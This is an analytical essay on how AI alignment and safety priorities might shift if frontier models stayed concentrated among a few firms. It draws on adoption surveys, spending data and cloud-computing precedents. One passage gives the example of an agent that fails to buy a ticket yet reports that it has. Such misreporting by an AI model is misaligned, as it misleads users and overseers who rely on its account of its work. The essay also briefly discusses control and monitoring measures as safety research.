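# How AI alignment priorities would shift if frontier models stayed a niche enterprise tool

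## The scenario, its variants and where safety effort goes now

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also deals with accidents, deliberate abuse and system security. Researchers and funders in both fields set their priorities partly by guessing who will use the most capable models, for what, and how much freedom the models will have to act.

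Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, could end up as a specialist's tool. In this scenario, called narrow adoption here, a small number of firms, mostly in software, finance and technical services, would give the models a large share of their work, and everyone else would use them lightly or not at all. Narrow adoption would change which harms to worry about, because some require AI systems to be in use across the economy, while others require only one company with a very good model and a reason to run it.

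More than a billion people use AI, but deep use of the best models could stay niche. Breadth of use is how many people or organisations use a model at all, and depth is how much work, money and decision-making each of them hands over to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, noted in September 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users had been using them on any given day. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Their use rose dramatically after OpenAI made the switch between models automatic, so a single product change can make use of the best models much less niche.

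A tool can also be niche in different ways. It can have few users, many users who all work in a few sectors, or users everywhere who use it for only a few tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor see roughly the last pattern in medicine. Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but the survey's definition of use includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

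These meanings have different implications for safety. If the models have few users, there are few places where something can go wrong, but also few people to notice. If only a few sectors use them, the risk depends largely on which ones, since many people rely on banks without ever using the banks' software. Limiting the models to a few tasks may be the least reassuring case, although it sounds the most reassuring, because those tasks could include writing software that runs everywhere else and building the next AI model.

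### Some terms, with examples

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Paris opens a booking website, chooses a flight and pays for it.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose an AI agent booking a holiday gets lost on the booking page, never buys the ticket, and then reports that it has. The example comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and their best-known opponents, who all thought such failures might still happen in 2029. The user in this example would miss a holiday, but the same failure in an agent that maintained a bank's payment system could do much more harm.

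Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to search a hospital's software for a way in.

A threat model describes step by step how a particular harm would come about and what it requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) goes through the requirements of a biological attack. A model might supply information, but the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. We can then ask whether each requirement depends on many people using frontier models or only on the attacker using them.

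Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release or without any release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own internal deployment in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Its staff at first copied snippets of code from a chatbot into their editors. By 2025–2026 they had agents that wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. The furthest stage of this progression would be automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

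### Why use might stay narrow

The least dramatic cause is weak demand. The models are on sale, but most firms buy little because the cost is high, the returns are poor, or they are slow to reorganise in the ways needed to benefit. Weak demand does nothing to stop misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A gang doesn't have to go through procurement as a hospital's IT department does, so weak demand might even favour the attacker.

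Niche use could also affect the developers' finances. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* observes that wide deployment is one major way AI companies justify the scale of their spending. Without it, the spending would be harder to defend, and progress in the models might slow. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if investors stayed patient or the few heavy users paid enough.

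Under restricted supply, other firms want the model but cannot have it because a developer or a government limits access. With vetted access, a developer releases a model, or its less restricted version, only to organisations it has approved, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Governments can go further. Lawfare reported that in 2026 the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

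A developer can also restrict a model's use for particular tasks while still selling it generally. The programmer Willison (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5's answers on certain kinds of AI research without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

Unlike weak demand, restricted supply also keeps attackers out, at least for a while. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it will last a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow the frontier closely. The drawback of restriction is that the company that built the model can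 keep using it internally while nearly everyone who might find fault with it has no access.

Legal and liability barriers may also keep a firm from using a model for its most important work, even if it wants the model and can buy it. These barriers include medical device rules, the European Union's AI Act, professional codes and the risk of a malpractice suit. They constrain supervised professions but not criminals, and they hardly affect AI developers, whom the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) describes as lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI.

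They may also lead people to use AI unofficially. The same reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, mostly with little involvement from their institutions. That is much higher than the 12% above, most likely because the two surveys counted different things. But if even part of the gap is unofficial use, doctors may be using AI often, with nobody monitoring it, in hospitals whose official procedures don't include it.

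The causes also differ in how long they last. The American restrictions of 2026 ended that same year, whereas firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. In practice several causes will operate together, and one may not block a threat that another would.

### The case for slow diffusion

Most of the argument that weak demand and legal barriers will hold AI back comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, will be transformative, but over decades and under human control throughout.

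*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four things that are often grouped together as "AI progress." Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to firms, laws and norms. In slides with the same title for a World Bank audience, Narayanan split the process into four stages and gave each one its own measure and a list of what slows it.

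| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether people work better with the tool | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
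| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 high-stakes applications in which organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. They found that most still ran on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, and give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model had been using information that revealed the diagnosis.

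Outside such settings, they point to how little time people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. They compare this to electricity, which brought no productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. Similarly, AI systems have to learn knowledge that firms never write down, and they have to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Learning is even slower where mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades of careful road testing.

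From this the two conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when companies develop it. If so, how fast the models improve does not directly determine how much harm they do, and institutions get many chances to step in. The essay does not apply this claim to narrow adoption, but it would imply that limited deployment carries little risk from accidents and misalignment. Misuse is the exception, for the reason already given.

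The evidence is uneven. The sepsis tool and the risk scores belong to an older kind of AI that an institution had to buy and install, and the work-hours figure is more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a long period of narrow use, but it is a further assumption that this period could become permanent. They do not predict that adoption will stay narrow. They wrote in their September 2025 guide that AI will not "become a niche like crypto that most people can ignore", and Narayanan forecasts in his slides that generative AI will come to mediate most knowledge work.

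### The reply: a few adopters may be enough

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves to far beyond human ability. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group first disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, citing the doctors who use ChatGPT as one example. Hospitals are cautious, but individuals can start using a general chatbot without installing anything or asking a committee. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so studying the most conservative ones gives the wrong answer.

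The actors whose adoption matters most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The group writes that most of its case for why AI is important "revolves around these three groups". AI use inside the companies is lightly regulated and their staff are highly skilled, so the usual obstacles to adoption barely apply there. A world in which schools, insurers and most manufacturers ignored frontier models would therefore be fully compatible with *AI 2027*, and narrow adoption is at most weak evidence against the fast view.

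Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* distinguishes the two views by where decisive progress happens. In *AI 2027* it happens in relative isolation in a research lab, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor it comes from feedback between research and real-world use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, narrow adoption would slow the technology's progress, because models would have fewer real situations to learn from. A developer with enough money could keep improving its models with hardly any customers if *AI 2027* is right.

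Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better AI systems) is achieved. In his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan repeated that the framework is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he was not very worried about self-improvement.

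The dispute therefore depends on whether AI research can be automated, and people close to the work disagree about that. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to expect AI research to be automated end to end. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that the leading American developers have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering.

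Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues reported contrary evidence in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026). They gave frontier agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them early based on poor data, and they mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. The test covered only two papers, the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and newer models have come out since. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that agents have sped up work where success is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently.

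Partial automation is therefore common ground, and what remains is how much the unautomated part holds back the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan invoke Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If half of the work becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes not quite twice as fast, but if 95% of it does, research goes about 17 times as fast. A modest disagreement about *p*, the share of the work that is sped up, therefore leads to very different forecasts. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that self-improvement is real but that too much is lost along the way for a sudden takeoff. It also describes two or perhaps three companies consolidating their hold on the best models, which is a different kind of narrowness from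 niche use.

The flight to Paris comes from a joint statement that the two camps published in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until there was "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. If such systems were developed and deployed within the decade, they wrote, nothing would be normal. They also agreed on more about safety than their public quarrel would suggest. Both camps said that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them autonomous control over critical systems. They agreed that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, in part because defenders learn to use it.

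Narrow adoption is hard to regard as a safety measure on either view, because it would give defenders less practice and, if supply were restricted, could leave the most capable models where outsiders see the least of them.

### Where safety effort goes now

Work on the risks of advanced AI falls roughly into work on the model, on its surroundings and on society. Alignment research is work on the model. The joint statement lists current lines of this research: interpretability (finding out what happens inside the model), chain-of-thought monitorability (whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people struggle to check) and the science of generalisation (how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations).

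Control limits the damage an AI system can do if alignment has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay takes many of its examples of control from older engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. Resilience, or adaptation, leaves the AI system unchanged and strengthens defenses elsewhere, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or finding security flaws in a power company's software before an attacker does.

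It is clearer which of these gets more effort than how much each gets. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts adaptation with "capability-modifying" measures, which change what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them. It presents adaptation as a crucial complement to those measures that deserves more attention. Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor were still calling resilience under-emphasised. They blamed government more than researchers, because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, while an order to a handful of AI companies needs only the executive branch. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers, which both camps support.

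Both judgements come from people who want more spent on adaptation, and neither is backed by a count. Numbers would help, though each kind is incomplete. A count of papers misses the work that AI companies do but don't publish, which probably includes much of their monitoring of their own agents. Staff counts depend on who has "safety" in their job title, and would leave out a hospital security engineer who works on resilience under another name. Grant totals omit companies' internal spending. Surveys of experts record what people think is important, which can be very different from what they work on.

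The baseline is therefore rough. Considerable safety effort goes to the models and to who may have them, and less goes to the places where harm would occur. We can describe a change from this baseline as more or less of some kind of work, but not as a percentage of the field.

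## How concentrated business use of frontier models is in 2026

About a quarter of American firms use AI, and that share is rising, but a small minority account for most of the spending. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and sells expense software, tracks what its customers spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of this spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narrow adoption therefore seems to describe current spending well, even though it looks doubtful as a forecast of how many firms will use AI.

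### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best count of firms that use AI. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so it surveys each firm every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, so a firm that asked a chatbot to polish one job advert counts the same as a firm that hands most of its programming to agents.

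In the survey round that ended on May 3, 2026, 19.8% of firms said they used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the Information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in Finance and Insurance, and about 14% in Retail Trade. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows an overall rate of 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4 and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, up from 17.3% a year earlier.

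The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* objected that this left out finance, sales and customer service. Measured use nearly doubled to 18% once the Bureau asked about any business function, so figures from before and after the change can't be meaningfully compared. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old term. Willison wondered whether this would affect the answers. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so it doesn't seem to have confused many people.

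Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Across the six surveys up to early October, AI use averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 staff, against 21% to 24% in every size class below 50 staff. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers.

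Counting firms understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted rate was 50% to 60%.

The same paper shows that most of this use was shallow. Of the firms that used AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and just 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

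Business use of AI looks more widespread in Britain than in the United States. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April. It found that 32% used AI, double the 16% of a year earlier, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The American rate in those months was between 17% and 20%. I would not read much into the gap, because the American survey used a form about the past fortnight instead of phone interviews, but the doubling in Britain is harder to dismiss.

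### Why the surveys disagree

AI use seems much more common in surveys of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Allen compared three American estimates from late 2025: 18% of firms in the Census survey, 41% of workers in a household survey about generative AI, and 78% in a survey of executives that weights firms by employment.

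Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because the surveys sample and count different things. That is surely part of the reason, but weighting by employment cannot explain the 46-point gap between 78% and the Census working paper's 32%, which was already employment-weighted and came from almost the same time. That gap presumably comes from who responds and what they think counts as use. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, while people filling in the Census form may think only substantial use counts.

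Even if the executives in the four-country survey are right about how widely firms use AI, use was light in most places. They themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In the American household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

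Most of these questions are also about AI in general. For most of 2026 the Census form listed machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so a firm could answer yes without using a frontier model. In the executive survey that found 78% using AI, the figure for large language models was 54%. The share using the most capable models must be smaller still, though none of these surveys measures it.

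### Who pays for it

Ramp's data track frontier models more closely because they record payments to the companies that make the models. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). A business counts as an adopter if it pays for an AI product or service. The index therefore misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

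In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI. That is more than twice the Census rate of AI use, even though paying for AI should be a stricter test than using it. Ramp's customers are firms that chose its kind of card and expense software, and they probably lean towards young technology companies. Some Census respondents may also not know what their colleagues pay for. The 56.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, and Ramp's data are more useful for comparing its customers with one another.

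The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, compared with $801 for the top 10% and $16.32 for the median firm. The top 1% therefore spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm, which spent less than many people pay for one chatbot subscription. Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and says that spending is not spreading beyond those sectors.

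Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but more firms used AI in sales and marketing than in any other department. Counting firms would therefore lead a safety researcher to worry about misleading adverts, while the spending data suggests focusing on code.

Kharazian doesn't define the 80% figure, but a Chinese news report, 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大* ("Cracks in the AI trade widen"), specifies that it refers to revenue from businesses, which excludes consumer subscriptions. The figure is probably an extrapolation, because Ramp sees its own customers' payments but not the two companies' accounts. The news report also cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. According to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers provided nearly a quarter of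 its revenue in 2025.

The 46% and 80% figures can both be true, because they cover different companies and different pools of customers and revenue. But firm size alone would concentrate spending. If every American firm spent the same amount per employee, the 0.9% with at least 250 employees would still account for 56% of the total. Spending per employee is therefore better evidence of unusually deep use than the 80% figure is.

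Some of the biggest buyers resell what they buy. Cursor, an AI code editor, spends heavily on Claude to serve users at many other companies, but it counts as a single Anthropic customer. Payments can therefore be more concentrated than use, and the revenue figures probably understate how many organisations rely on the models.

Even among paying businesses, the best model can be a niche product. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when it came out in July, twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that a month later, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Under a broader definition that includes the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models, frontier models accounted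 for 69.5% of spending in October.

### One economy, counted two ways

A simplified example shows the difference between how many firms pay for AI and how much each one spends. If Ramp's October figures applied to 1,000 firms with 100 employees each, 568 firms (56.8%) would pay for AI and 432 would pay nothing. Of the paying firms, 10 would spend as much as the top 1%, 90 as much as the top 10%, and 468 as much as the median firm.

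| Number of firms | Monthly spending per employee | Monthly total | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,200 | $10.20 million | 56% |
| 90 | $801 | $7.21 million | 40% |
| 468 | $16.32 | $0.76 million | 4% |
| 432 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Most firms in this economy have adopted AI, but a tenth of all firms do 96% of the spending on it. The 468 light users make up 82% of adopters and account for only 4% of the AI companies' revenue.

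The top ten firms' share is 56% in this example rather than 80% because the example uses medians and makes every firm the same size. Their share would be about 80% if they spent an average of about $32,000 per employee, or if they had roughly three times as many staff as the others. Either seems plausible, since a few very large spenders can pull an average well above the median.

### How much firms leave to the models

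Spending is only a rough guide to autonomy. A firm can run up a large bill just from its staff asking a model thousands of questions, and an agent with access to the payroll can do a lot of damage even if it costs little to run.

Anthropic measures delegation more directly in its Economic Index, a continuing study of how people use Claude. It samples conversations every day, and an automated classifier rates how much the user leaves to Claude's judgement in each one, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The 2026 edition compares Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the company's chat and Cowork products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared.

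About two thirds of that difference came from people handing over more of the same task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

Better models explain only part of this. Opus, then among Anthropic's most capable models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations using the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product people use seems to affect how much they delegate, regardless of the model.

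A gap of 0.37 on a five-point scale could matter more than its size suggests, because the average gives a session in which an agent rewrites a database the same weight as one in which it fixes a typo. The data come from one company's customers, but they suggest that the most capable models and the most delegation occur together in coding tools, which is also where most of the money goes.

Stevens (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's business customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of ordinary card transactions was almost the same, at 6.5%. If agents were working around the clock, their use would be spread fairly evenly over the week, and Sunday would have about 14% of it.

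The data are better evidence that people start agents' work than that they supervise it. A programmer who starts an agent on Tuesday morning and checks the result after lunch uses many tokens during office hours but sees little of what the agent does. The weekly pattern makes it unlikely that large fleets of agents are running without human prompting, at least among Ramp's customers. But it doesn't show how long agents run between checks, which matters more for the chance that a misaligned agent does harm unnoticed.

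Spending data also leave out AI companies' internal use of their own models, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't buy tokens from themselves. They may be the heaviest users of all.

### Signs that use is spreading

The best evidence against lasting concentration comes from customer support. Support teams' share of Ramp's classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, second only to engineering. The fall in engineering spending from its summer highs could explain only a little of this sixteenfold rise. Kharazian thinks firms may be putting models into customer service chatbots. Whatever the cause, such a fast rise makes it risky to assume that today's heavy users will remain the only ones.

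The share of firms using AI is growing in every national survey cited here. The Census rate rose by almost eight percentage points in a year. Firms surveyed for the working paper expected use to reach 22% within six months, and it did so in early August, slightly later than expected. In Finland, where AI use was already much more common, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), from the national statistics office Tilastokeskus, reports that 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 points in a year. The lowest rate, in construction, was 32%. But only 29% of Finnish firms used AI that generates language or code, the category that includes frontier language models.

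It is less clear that depth of use is evening out. The median firm's spending per employee rose by $0.93 in October, which Kharazian calls sluggish. That is an increase of about 6%, enough to double spending in a year if that rate continued. But the median firm starts from so little that after doubling every year for five years, it would still spend less per employee than the top 10% do now. Spending by the top 1% rose by 9% in October.

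Over a slightly longer period, the gap hardly changed. PYMNTS reports Ramp's July medians as $7,400 for the top 1% and $11.95 for the middle firm, a ratio of about 620, compared with 625 in October. This comparison is shaky because SaaStr says the same index shows the heaviest spenders peaking in July, and Ramp may have revised its figures in between. YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers nearly doubled their share of its revenue in a year, which suggests more concentration.

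Because prices are falling, spending data may be slow to show increases in how deeply firms use AI. The average price that Ramp's businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a single month, and the number of tokens they bought grew faster than the amount they spent. A small firm could be giving AI much more work while its bill stayed the same.

AI could also spread widely while frontier models stay niche. Kharazian expects customer service to run mostly on cheaper, faster models, since answering a question about a late parcel rarely requires the best one. If other departments follow the same pattern, most firms could come to depend on AI without buying much use of frontier models. That had not happened by October, when frontier models' share of spending was up slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

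## What cloud and enterprise software suggest about how long concentration lasts

Cloud computing lets firms rent computers, storage and software over the internet instead of owning them. It took eleven years to spread from about a fifth of firms in the European Union to just over half, and only a minority still use it for anything demanding. If frontier models followed the same path, heavy use could stay limited well into the 2030s before eventually spreading.

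### How the cloud spread

Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006. Eight years later, 19% of EU firms with at least ten staff bought such services, according to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014). The table shows cloud adoption among small firms (10 to 49 staff) and large ones (250 or more) from 2014 on. Its figures come from Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) and, for later years, Thiopoulou's *Half of the Businesses in Cyprus Use Cloud Computing* (2026).

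| Year | All firms | Small firms | Large firms | Gap between large and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19% | 17% | 35% | 18 points |
| 2018 | 26% | 23% | 56% | 33 points |
| 2023 | 45.3% | 41.8% | 77.8% | 36 points |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 49.3% | 84.7% | 35 points |

Only the first two rows include Britain. Including it makes little difference, since EUbusiness gives 17.8% for 2014, which is probably the figure without Britain.

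The gap in cloud adoption between large and small firms nearly doubled in four years and has hardly narrowed since. Small firms were still less likely to buy cloud services in 2025 than large firms had been in 2018, which puts them more than seven years behind, but more of them did adopt the cloud over time. A widening gap between heavy and light users of AI is therefore poor evidence that the light users will stay light.

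The sectors that lead in AI also led in the cloud. In 2014, 45% of information and communication firms and 27% of professional and technical firms bought cloud services, and no other sector was above 20%. By 2025 the two leading sectors had reached 83% and 67%, and almost all the others were between 40% and 62%. Most of the economy now buys cloud services at roughly the rate the information sector did eleven years earlier.

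AI use is more skewed towards large firms than cloud use was at a similar stage. In 2025, 20% of all EU firms used AI, compared with 55% of large firms, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Eurostat counts firms, not spending, so its data can't be used to tell whether cloud spending was ever as concentrated as spending on frontier models is.

American firms took up the cloud faster, though it is hard to say by how much. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) uses Census Bureau survey data for 2017. Among firms that performed at least one IT function and gave a definite answer, 54% bought a cloud service. Including estimates for firms that skipped the questions or didn't know raises the figure to 78%. Both figures leave out firms with no IT, so they are higher than a European-style count would be.

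The American gap by size was also smaller. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table *Digitalization and cloud computing for all firms and single-unit firms*, 41% of firms with one to four staff used the cloud, compared with 63% of those with 100 to 249. Among firms with fewer than ten staff, Zolas and colleagues found that about 74% of the youngest used it, compared with 58% of those more than 20 years old. New firms have no existing servers to replace, which may also help explain why so many of the heaviest AI spenders are young companies.

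### Email first, computing power much later

These surveys count a firm as a cloud user even if it rents only an email service. Eurostat also asks cloud users which services they buy. Multiplying the share of cloud users that buy a service by the share of firms that use the cloud gives the share of all EU firms that buy that service.

| Service | 2014 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 13% | 18% | 45% |
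| File storage | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| Databases | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Computing power for the firm's own software | 3% | 6% | 15% |

In 2025, fewer firms rented computing power for their own software than had bought any cloud service in 2014. Deep use grew proportionally faster than email. But the share of cloud users that kept a database in the cloud fell from 48% in 2018 to 45.5% in 2025, which suggests that newcomers mostly wanted the simple services.

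American firms followed a similar pattern, using the cloud most often for billing and security and least often for data analysis. Even so, 19.5% of all firms used it for data analysis, according to *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper based on the same survey.

Some business software has stayed concentrated among large firms for much longer. Enterprise resource planning systems, which tie together a firm's accounts, stock and orders, have been sold for decades. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that 89% of large EU firms and 41% of small ones used such a system in 2025. For business intelligence software, which analyses data to support decisions, the figures were 69% and 11%.

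Business intelligence software is probably the best precedent for a tool that stays niche, and it closely resembles frontier models in that both help people make decisions. It has probably stayed niche because the owner of a small business, such as a twelve-person bakery, can see how the business is doing without a dashboard. A frontier model could also help that owner answer a supplier's letter or check a lease, so the precedent may not carry over.

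### Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Employers can add Copilot, an AI assistant, for a list price of $30 per person per month. The share of subscribers who have Copilot is a useful measure because their employers already have the software, the supplier and the contract, and only need to decide whether to add Copilot.

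Microsoft first published its number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers, or 3.3%. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, notes that this excludes people using the basic Copilot Chat without a paid licence. By July Microsoft had 30 million paid seats, which the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts at roughly 7%. Office 365 for IT Pros, in *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026), estimates 464 million total seats, which would make the share nearer 6.5%. Microsoft gave no new total in October.

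Copilot seats doubled in six months, though discounts of 20% to 40% for many customers helped. If they kept doubling at that rate, every Microsoft 365 subscriber would have Copilot by the middle of 2028. Growth could be very uneven, because one decision by a large employer can cover its whole workforce. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Volkswagen plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. That is about 1% of all the seats sold by July.

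A paid seat is weak evidence of heavy use, since an employee may never open the assistant. Employees who do use it may not get a frontier model, because nine in ten Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that picks a model by quality, speed and cost.

### Why early figures cannot reveal the ceiling

Whether 7% is the start of something universal or a quarter of the way to a low plateau depends on the shape of the curve. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

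share(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t0*)))

Here *t* is the time in years, and share(*t*) is the percentage of firms using the technology at that time. *L* is the ceiling that the share approaches, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The midpoint, *t0*, is when the share reaches half of *L* and is growing fastest. The exponential function, exp, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets.

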